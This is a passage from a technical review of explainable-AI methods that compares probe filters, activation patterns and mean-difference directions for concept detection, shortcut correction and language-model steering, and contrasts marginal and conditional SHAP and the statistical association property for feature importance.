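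Rescaling an activation also changes the pattern and the filter in opposite ways. In another toy experiment, Pahde and colleagues multiplied the first entry by 1,000. The pattern becomes (1000, 0) and still points along the concept. In an unpenalised logistic probe, the first weight shrinks by a factor of 1,000, which leaves the predictions unchanged. A nearly perfect filter of (1, 0.01) therefore becomes (0.001, 0.01), which is 84° from the concept. Scaling the activations before training reduces this problem, but Pahde and colleagues say researchers often skip it.

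A penalty on large weights also rotates the filter. In the discriminant formula, a ridge penalty replaces C with C + λI, and as λ grows, the filter turns towards the mean difference. Two researchers with the same data can therefore get different concept directions by choosing different penalties. Pahde and colleagues also found that SVM directions changed with the random seed when the groups overlapped. The mean difference doesn't depend on a penalty or a seed, though it too varies from sample to sample.

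### Concepts inserted into images

To measure a concept direction in a real network, Pahde and colleagues inserted concepts into images. They printed a timestamp on 1% of the melanoma pictures in ISIC2019, a collection of 25,331 photographs of skin lesions. In a set of 12,611 hand X-rays divided into five age groups, they brightened 20% of the images from one group. Their third dataset contains computer-generated birds in ten classes. Each class has one defining body part, such as a yellow beak of a certain shape, and the other parts vary at random.

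The experiments used VGG16, ResNet18 and EfficientNet-B0, trained on each dataset. For every test image, the true concept direction was defined as the change in the activations when the concept was added. In all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, the mean difference had a significantly higher cosine similarity with these changes than SVM weights did. The SVM was better at separating images with the concept from those without it. Scaling the activations brought the filters closer to the true direction, but the mean difference was still closer.

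This result partly follows from the definition of the true direction. If researchers add a concept to images chosen at random, the difference between the group averages estimates the average change. The experiment is more informative about the filters, because it shows that their deviation also occurs in trained networks, not only in two-dimensional examples.

### Testing sensitivity to a concept

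Researchers use concept directions to draw conclusions about a network. TCAV, a test that Been Kim and others introduced in 2018, takes the dot product of the gradient of a class score and the concept direction. The result, the network's sensitivity, estimates how the class score would change if the concept became stronger. The TCAV score is the share of images with positive sensitivity, and a score of 0.5 is supposed to mean that the concept has no consistent influence.

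Pahde and colleagues test this on a linear model with weights (1, −1) and a concept that runs along (1, 1). Adding the concept leaves the output unchanged, so the sensitivity should be zero. Suppose the data also contain independent noise of variance 0.1 and a distractor of variance 1. If the distractor runs along the first axis, the filter is proportional to (0.09, 1) and the sensitivity is −0.91. If it runs along the second axis, the filter is proportional to (1, 0.09) and the sensitivity is +0.91. The gradient is the same for every image, so the TCAV score is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second, although the concept has no effect on the output in either case.

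The mean difference gives a sensitivity of zero at every distractor angle. With a finite sample, the sensitivity would be small but nonzero, and because TCAV counts only signs, the score could still be 0 or 1. Better directions therefore don't remove the need to check the size of the sensitivity.

On the artificial birds, a network has to use the part that defines each class, so the TCAV score should be far from 0.5. In VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, the mean difference reached the maximum distance of 0.5, but the filters did not. In ResNet18, all the methods reached it. This measure ignores whether the score is above or below 0.5, so a direction that was consistently backwards would also reach the maximum.

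### Correcting a network that uses a shortcut

Concept directions can also help stop a network from using a misleading clue. Pahde and colleagues did this by training the network further with a penalty on its squared sensitivity to the concept.

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) explains why this requires the pattern, citing the 2013 brain-imaging paper. When the concept changes, the activations move along the pattern by the same amount, so a linear readout ignores the concept only if its weights are perpendicular to the pattern. In the two-feature example, (y + e, e), a readout with weights (1, 1) is perpendicular to the filter, (1, −1), so a penalty along the filter would be zero. But the readout's output is y + 2e, which still rises with the concept.

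The same applies to erasing a concept from the activations. If we remove the component along the filter, both entries become y/2 + e, and another probe can still detect the concept. Removing the component along the pattern leaves (0, e), which no longer contains y. Fel and colleagues point out that LEACE, a widely used erasure method, measures the concept with the filter and subtracts that amount along the pattern.

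The next table shows the accuracy of the networks that Pahde and colleagues corrected, measured on test images that all contain the misleading timestamp or brightness. They tried four kinds of filter, and the table gives the best one in each row. The last column shows how the pattern correction affected accuracy on clean images.

| Network and clue | Before correction | Best filter | Pattern | Clean images, before and after |
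|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, brightness | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.78, 0.78 |
| VGG16, timestamp | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.69 | 0.82, 0.80 |
| ResNet18, brightness | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.76, 0.75 |
| ResNet18, timestamp | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.84, 0.76 |
| EfficientNet-B0, brightness | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.79, 0.74 |
| EfficientNet-B0, timestamp | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.87, 0.86 |

The pattern did better in five of the six cases, by a very wide margin for timestamps in VGG16. In ResNet18, it improved results on timestamps but lowered them by eight points on clean images.

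The differences were smaller for clues that occur naturally in ISIC2019. On test images with plasters (band-aids) pasted onto them, the pattern improved VGG16 from 0.75 to 0.79, and the best filters improved it to 0.78. For rulers, the pattern improved it from 0.72 to 0.79 and the best filters to 0.77. For skin markers, no method made any difference. In EfficientNet-B0, the pattern correction for plasters lowered accuracy by three points on both kinds of image. The pattern reduced the share of VGG16's relevance that fell on the plaster from 0.51 to 0.31, while the best filter reduced it to 0.43. But those shares come from LRP, which Clark and colleagues found can highlight a watermark even when the network has not learned it as a clue.

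Fel and colleagues compared a range of directions. They trained classifiers on 2,066 pictures in which every waterbird appeared over water and every landbird over land, and penalised reliance on the background. They measured success by accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. Each candidate direction maximised the product of its squared correlation with the background and its variance raised to the power γ. A γ of 0 gives the discriminant filter, 1 gives the mean difference, and very large values give the direction in which activations vary most, whatever the cause.

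The filter did worst, with an accuracy of about 61% for a linear readout and 63% for a nonlinear one. Accuracy rose quickly with γ, levelled off between 1 and 2, and then fell. The nonlinear readout did about 1.5 points better near γ = 1.5 than at the mean difference, so the mean difference is one of many good choices. Estimation error may explain some of the filter's poor result, because a discriminant filter needs the inverse of the covariance matrix, which is hard to estimate from few examples. Fel and colleagues estimated these directions from only 512 validation images, with 384 activations each.

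### Detecting and steering in language models

Researchers can *steer* a language model by adding a vector to its activations, for example to make its answers more positive. Many use a probe's weights as this vector. The weights of a probe that detects a concept well can be a poor choice, because cancelling distractors improves detection, whereas steering should change the concept and little else.

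Suppose the activations are (y + e, e) and a probe recovers y with the filter (1, −1). Adding (1, 0) to the activations raises y by 1 and leaves e unchanged. Adding half the filter, (½, −½), also raises y by 1 but lowers e by ½. If y were sentiment and e formality, the second change would make the text more positive and less formal. The probe's output would rise by 1 in both cases, so it can't show the drop in formality.

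Sadeghi and Becker tested this in LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, and explicitly invoke the filter and pattern argument. They used directions of the form

(C + λI)⁻¹(m₁ − m₀)

which run from a discriminant-like probe at small λ to the mean difference at large λ. They give λ as a multiple of the average within-group variance per activation. The concepts were truthfulness, with questions from the TruthfulQA benchmark, and sentiment, with 2,000 Yelp reviews. A longer push changes a model more, so they compared all directions at the same side effect, which they measured as the change in the model's next-word predictions on 200 unrelated sentences.

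Detection was best when λ was about one to three times the average variance, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. Steering was strongest when λ was 10 to 316 times the average variance, which puts the direction much closer to the mean difference. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best steering direction was at least as close to the mean difference as the best probe was. On detection, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that examples with and without a behaviour overlap considerably along the mean difference, although a linear classifier separates them fairly well.

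The next table gives the steering effect of the direction at one times the average variance, divided by the effect of the mean difference. The first of these directions is close to the best probe. The original runs used somewhat different texts for the probe and the steered model. Sadeghi and Becker then repeated the experiment with matching texts.

| Concept and model | Original texts | Matching texts |
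|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, LLaMA | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.64 | 1.30 |
| Sentiment, LLaMA | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 0.79 | 0.34 |
| Sentiment, Gemma | 1.00 | 0.54 |

The mean difference steered better in most cases, often by a factor of three or more. Truthfulness in Gemma was the exception, mainly because the effect of the mean difference fell from 0.56 to 0.19 with the matching texts. A direction between the two ends sometimes did better than either. For sentiment, it beat the mean difference by 27% to 56% with the original texts, but with the matching texts the only clear gain left was 31%, in Qwen.

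Sadeghi and Becker predicted the shape of these curves by assuming that only the part of a push along the mean difference affects behaviour. Directions at the probe end had a cosine similarity of only 0.25 to 0.46 with the mean difference, and the limit on side effects allowed them to be just 1.3 to 1.5 times as long. The predicted and measured curves correlated at 0.91 to 1.00. But the predictions for Gemma were too low throughout, because its mean difference has a large component that helps with neither detection nor steering.

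The filter and pattern argument doesn't guarantee this result, because it describes how activations vary in the data, whereas the effect of steering depends on what later layers do with the change. The gap between the mean difference and the probe differed across models when Sadeghi and Becker steered towards a third concept, "unknown", so that the models would decline to answer factual questions. Among questions that LLaMA had answered wrongly and inconsistently, the mean difference raised refusals by 44 percentage points and the probe by 32. In Qwen the figures were 30 and 28, and in Gemma both were 18.

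An earlier benchmark seems to contradict the claim that filters detect better. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested detection and steering on two sizes of Gemma-2, with 500 concepts per task and 144 training examples per concept. The mean difference was among the best methods for detection. One likely reason is that a probe has to learn which distractors to cancel, and 144 examples are few for a model with thousands of activations per layer. The paper defines the mean difference and the linear probe without mentioning filters or patterns. Plain prompting steered the models better than any vector.

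Wu and colleagues also tested sparse autoencoders, which learn a large dictionary of directions without labels, and found them uncompetitive at both tasks. According to Fel and colleagues, the encoder of a sparse autoencoder acts as a filter that reads a feature from the activations, while the decoder acts as a pattern that writes the feature back. They recommend using the encoder to detect a concept and the decoder to specify one.

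### When the labels contain another concept

Like any pattern, the mean difference also includes whatever tends to occur with the concept. Suppose one activation equals the concept y and another equals a second concept c, both are −1 or 1, and c agrees with y in 90% of examples. The mean difference is (2, 1.6), so steering along it would change the second concept almost as much as the first. A least-squares probe would learn the filter (1, 0), because the first activation is enough to predict y, and in this case the filter is the better guide to the concept's direction.

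A probe cannot separate two concepts that always occur together, because nothing in the data distinguishes them. Fel and colleagues therefore assume that the concept varies independently of everything else in the examples used to estimate its direction. In their main bird experiments, they estimated the background direction from images of 64 birds, each shown over both land and water, so the species cancelled out of the difference between the land and water images. With that direction and a fixed image encoder, every version of the penalty they tried gave a worst-group accuracy above 94%.

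Such pairs are harder to make for text. In *AxBench*, GPT-4o-mini wrote the training examples that contain a concept, while the Gemma model under test wrote those that don't. The mean difference may therefore include the difference in style between the two models. The examples with a concept also came from a single genre, such as computer code, while the others came from a mix of genres.

The "unknown" direction has a similar problem. Sadeghi and Becker labeled a question "unknown" if none of six answers was correct, and in 68% to 92% of these cases the model's main answer was a refusal. They acknowledge that the mean difference mostly separates questions the model would refuse from questions it would answer correctly. Adding the direction unsurprisingly produced more refusals, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether the direction represents a lack of knowledge.

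If the second concept also has labels, regressing the activations on both labels together can separate the two concepts. In the example with y and c, the joint regression gives y the pattern (1, 0) and c the pattern (0, 1). This works only for labeled concepts, and Pahde and colleagues leave disentangling correlated concepts to future research.

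## Whether an explanation should describe the model or the data

A removal test credits a suppressor because the model predicts worse without it. A benchmark with known informative features counts that credit as a mistake. Both results can be correct because importance means that the model depends on the feature in the removal test, but that the feature is informative about the target in the benchmark.

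### Importance as association with the target

In the April 2026 version of *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe and colleagues argue that importance should imply association. An attribution method has the *statistical association property* if any non-zero importance it gives to a single feature (statistically significant, where the scores are estimates) indicates that the feature is statistically associated with the target:

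eⱼ indicates importance ⇒ xⱼ and y are not independent

The property requires any feature marked as important to be associated with the target, but a method may still leave out associated features. Even a map of all zeros would satisfy it, so Haufe and colleagues call the property necessary but not sufficient.

The argument for requiring important features to be associated with the target rests on how people use explanations. A radiologist who sees high importance on tissue with no known link to cancer may reject a good model. A biologist may spend months on a gene unrelated to the disease, and a doctor may try to change a variable that has no effect on the patient's outcome. All three assume that an important feature is associated with the target, so a method that also highlights features without this association can mislead them.

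People seem to read attributions as descriptions of the data. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists statements from published applied papers, including the claim that one feature is more important than another "for the underlying phenomenon". It finds that no standard attribution method supports such a claim without strong assumptions about how the data arise.

Haufe and colleagues also give a hiring example. A regulator wants to know whether a protected attribute, such as sex, unduly affects a model's decisions, and finds that the model puts a non-zero weight on it. The model may be using sex as information about work performance. Or it may be removing an irrelevant effect of sex from another feature, which makes the model's output independent of sex.

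Suppose a test overstates the ability of one sex by 5 points, and ability doesn't differ between the sexes. An accurate model subtracts 5 points from that group's scores. An attribution map that highlights sex could lead the regulator to ban the step that removes the bias.

Clark and colleagues say much the same about watermarks that are equally common in both classes. A network may use the watermark's structure to cancel its effect on the picture. "Correcting" such a network would be unnecessary and could make it less accurate.

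### Importance as influence on the output

Many researchers want an explanation to be faithful to the model. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's behaviour for a particular input. Under this definition, a map that left out a suppressor with a large weight would be wrong, because the model's output responds to the suppressor.

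*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives this view a causal basis. It distinguishes the true features of an object from the numbers the algorithm receives as inputs. These inputs cause the algorithm's output, whatever the causal relations in the outside world. We can therefore measure an input's effect by setting it to a value and drawing the other inputs from their joint distribution without conditioning on that value, as the marginal version of SHAP does.

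Janzing and colleagues objected to conditional SHAP, which infers unknown features from known ones. Their argument also applies to the critique of suppressor scores, although they were not replying to it. In their example, the model is f = x₁, and x₂ is an exact copy of x₁ that the model does not use. Each feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Conditional SHAP gives x₂ a score of ¼ when it is 1 and −¼ when it is 0, while marginal SHAP always gives it zero.

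They also compared the two versions on linear models, some trained on smartphone movement data, and marginal SHAP came closer to the correct scores. But they defined the correct score as the weight times the feature's distance from its average, which is the formula for marginal SHAP in a linear model. The comparison therefore tests whether the software computes marginal SHAP accurately more than whether marginal SHAP is the right way to define the scores.

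Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, explains why conditional SHAP can give credit to a feature the model does not use. When two features are correlated, its score for each is the average of the scores under two causal assumptions, that the first feature drives the second and that the second drives the first. Neither has to be true. Rozenfeld concludes that conditional SHAP treats correlation as causation. Marginal SHAP can feed the model impossible combinations of features, such as a child with a driving licence, but Rozenfeld considers this a practical problem rather than a flaw in the theory.

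### Loans and genes

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that both versions of SHAP have their uses. They tested the two versions in settings that they thought would suit one or the other.

For the first setting, Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, to predict which borrowers would default. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, then replaced up to ten of them, one at a time, with their average values. The predicted log-odds of default fell much further when the ranking used marginal Shapley values. An applicant who wants to change the bank's decision needs to know what the bank's model responds to, so they recommend attributions that are "true to the model" in this setting.

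No other ranking could have done better on this test than the marginal one, because the log-odds in a logistic regression are a linear function of the features, and a feature's marginal Shapley value is exactly the amount by which they fall when we set that feature to its average. The experiment also measured only the model's prediction. Haufe and colleagues point out that advice of this kind may change the prediction without changing the applicant's real chance of default.

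The second experiment used the activity of 1,000 genes in patients with acute myeloid leukaemia. Chen and colleagues picked 40 genes at random and simulated a drug response as the sum of their activity plus noise. They then trained a Lasso model, which tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the rest. The conditional SHAP ranking recovered more of the 40 genes at each position in the list than the marginal SHAP ranking did, because conditional SHAP gave credit to correlated genes that the Lasso had dropped. A biologist looking for genes to test would prefer the conditional ranking, which Chen and colleagues call "true to the data".

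Replacing the Lasso with an Elastic Net, which shares weight among correlated features, also let marginal SHAP find more of the genes. Fitting the Elastic Net took seconds, while preparing the conditional SHAP values took six hours on a laptop.

In a third example, Chen and colleagues predicted five-year mortality for 25,535 people from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Conditional SHAP gave credit to body mass index, although they had left it out of the model. They suggest using this to detect bias, because a model can depend on an excluded sensitive attribute through features correlated with it.

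A method that is "true to the data" can still lack the statistical association property. Wilming and colleagues showed that conditional SHAP also gives credit to suppressors. The gene experiment could not reveal this weakness because its simulated response was a plain sum of gene activity, so an ideal model had nothing to cancel.

### Changing the world and editing the input

An example from Haufe and colleagues shows how the two views differ. Let X₁ = Y − X₂, where X₂ is independent of the target Y. The model X₁ + X₂ recovers Y exactly. If Y is 2 and X₂ is 3, then X₁ is −1.

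| What happens | X₁ input | X₂ input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −1 | 3 | 2 |
| X₂ rises to 4 in the world | −2 | 4 | 2 |
| Someone changes only the X₂ input to 4 | −1 | 4 | 3 |
| The X₂ sensor breaks and reads 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

Haufe and colleagues write that interventions on X₂ would not affect the output, and they question whether such a model "uses" X₂. They are right about the output when X₂ changes in the world, because X₁ changes too and the sum stays the same. But editing only the model's input for X₂ changes the output, and so does a broken sensor. Janzing and colleagues' distinction between true features and inputs explains the difference.

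The same thing happens in the earlier example of blood pressure and age. As a patient ages, the normal level rises with the reading, so the model's risk estimate stays the same. If a clerk types 30 instead of 70 for a patient with a reading of 135, the model raises a false alarm. A hospital checking which data-entry errors are dangerous should rank age near the top, even though age is unrelated to the disease.

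Editing one input at a time can also give a positive importance score to a feature that is unrelated to the target. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann et al., 2024) gives the example of a model x₁ − x₂ whose two features are identical and unrelated to the target. The model outputs zero for every real case. Shuffling x₁ makes the two features differ and raises the mean squared error from 1 to 3, so permutation importance gives x₁ a score of 2.

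*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) proposes a rule that would exclude this result. Two models that agree on all inputs that can occur in the data must get the same attributions, so x₁ − x₂ would get the same scores as a model that always outputs zero. However, a broken sensor can produce inputs that never occur in the data, and the two models would then behave very differently despite having the same attributions.

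The rule doesn't generally settle the dispute over suppressors. If Y and X₂ can take any value, the edited input (−1, 4) is possible, because it occurs when Y is 3 and X₂ is 4.

### A feature the model ignores

The pattern can mislead in the opposite way. Suppose x₁ = y and x₂ = y + noise, and the model uses only x₁, so the filter is (1, 0). Both features rise by one unit on average when the output does, so the pattern is (1, 1). It gives x₂ as much importance as x₁, even though the model doesn't use x₂.

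This does not violate the statistical association property, because x₂ is associated with the target. It would still mislead a developer who wanted to know which inputs to keep. Haufe and colleagues accept that developers may need a list of all the features a model uses, and that no single explanation can meet every need.

PatternAttribution's product of filter and pattern handles both examples. The comparison below does not come from any of the papers, but follows directly from the formulas:

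| Output | Suppressor: X₁ = Y − X₂, model X₁ + X₂ | Ignored feature: x₁ = y, x₂ = y + noise, model x₁ |
|---|---|---|
| Filter | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Pattern | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Filter times pattern | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

Conditional SHAP credits the second feature in both examples. If all the variables are Gaussian, and Y, X₂ and the noise have variance 1, the suppressor's score is X₁/4 + X₂/2 and the ignored feature's score is X₂/4.

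The product also works for any linear model fitted by least squares without a penalty. A feature the model ignores has a weight of zero, and a feature independent of the target has a pattern entry of zero, as the algebra for linear models showed. The product is zero in both cases, so it has the statistical association property and satisfies the *Dummy* axiom, which Chen and colleagues use to defend marginal SHAP. This axiom requires a score of zero for any feature that never affects the output. The two requirements are compatible because each specifies only when a score must be zero.

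The guarantee holds only when the filter cancels the distractor completely. In the earlier example, the filter (1, −0.5) left half of the distractor in the output. The product there is (1.2, −0.2), so the suppressor gets some credit. The guarantee also doesn't hold for deep networks, as the two-layer example showed.

Even when the product works perfectly, it doesn't distinguish the ignored feature from the suppressor. Both get zero, although a broken sensor would ruin the prediction only if it measured the suppressor.

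### Five kinds of irrelevance

*Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) separates these questions formally by defining five ways a feature can be irrelevant. The table applies these definitions to the two examples.

| Kind | A feature is irrelevant if … | Suppressor | Ignored feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional | changing this input alone never changes the output | Relevant | Irrelevant |
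| Marginal | it is independent of the target | Irrelevant | Relevant |
| Conditional | it adds no information once we know the other features | Relevant | Irrelevant |
| Risk-based | the best achievable error is no higher without it | Relevant | Irrelevant |
| Causal | changing it in the world does not change the target | Irrelevant | Irrelevant |

Raskutti and colleagues simulated ten kinds of data. One contains an ignored feature, which has the same classification as in the last column. None of the ten contains a plain suppressor, but the suppressor column follows from their definitions.

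The two features differ in every row but the last. The statistical association property concerns marginal irrelevance, while the Dummy axiom concerns functional irrelevance. Raskutti and colleagues advise benchmarking methods against one another only when they target the same kind of irrelevance. Benchmarks based on statistical association go against this advice when they score the gradient, which targets functional irrelevance.

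Raskutti and colleagues also connect the definitions to fairness. *Demographic parity* requires the prediction to be independent of the protected attribute, and the hiring model that subtracts 5 points meets this standard. *Individual fairness* requires similar predictions for similar people, which they express as a gradient of zero for the attribute. The model fails this standard because it gives two applicants who both score 80 on the test predictions of 80 and 75 if they belong to different groups. A regulator who cares about individual fairness would be right to want the weight reported.

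Ewald and colleagues make a similar distinction for scientific uses. A doctor may ask which biomarkers are associated with a disease, or which ones a model needs for the best prediction. They argue that no importance score can answer both questions. *xplainfi* (2026), which describes software for computing such scores, warns that measures based on prediction error describe how much predictions rely on a feature and do not measure statistical dependence in general.

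### Where the association requirement is too strict

Haufe and colleagues hold that the statistical association property is necessary for checking models, making discoveries and choosing interventions. The case is strong for interventions, but the property can hinder model checking and discovery.

One of their examples of discovery is a disease that depends on a complex interaction between unknown genes. If two genes interact as in the XOR problem, a method with the property would have to give both a score of zero and would miss the discovery. The causal Shapley values of Martin and Haufe would credit both genes. In proving that these values have the property, Martin and Haufe assume that causally connected variables are also statistically associated, which is false for XOR. Such perfect cancellation may be rare in real data, but weak individual effects combined with a strong interaction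 would cause a milder version of the problem.

The property can also hide a defect in a model. Suppose the features are the target y and a noise variable n, both with variance 1, and a badly trained model computes y + ½n. A developer would want to know that the model uses n, since it makes every prediction worse. But an explanation with the property must give n no importance, because n is independent of y. The filter is (1, 0.5), the pattern is (0.8, 0.4) and their product is (0.8, 0.2), so all three give n some importance.

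Requiring that highlighted features be associated with the target is therefore right for claims about the outside world. But the same requirement can rule out a correct warning that a model relies on a feature with no such association.

### Which question each output answers

The filter of a linear model shows how much the output would change if we changed one input and left the others alone. It is the right explanation for someone worried about a faulty sensor, a typing error or an applicant who alters one entry on a form.

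The pattern shows how much higher a feature is in the data, on average, when the model's output is one unit higher. This is useful to a brain researcher who wants to locate a signal, but it doesn't show whether the model uses the feature.

The product divides up the output's variation. Its entry for feature j is

wⱼaⱼ = Cov(wⱼxⱼ, output) / Var(output)

which is the share of the output's variance that comes through that feature's term. The shares add up to 1, although some may be negative. The product suits someone who wants to know which features account for the differences between predictions, after the distractors have cancelled.

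Comparing the filter with the pattern gives more information than multiplying them. A large weight with a zero pattern entry indicates a feature that the model uses to cancel the distractor, like sex in the hiring model. A zero weight with a large pattern entry indicates a feature that varies with the output but that the model ignores.
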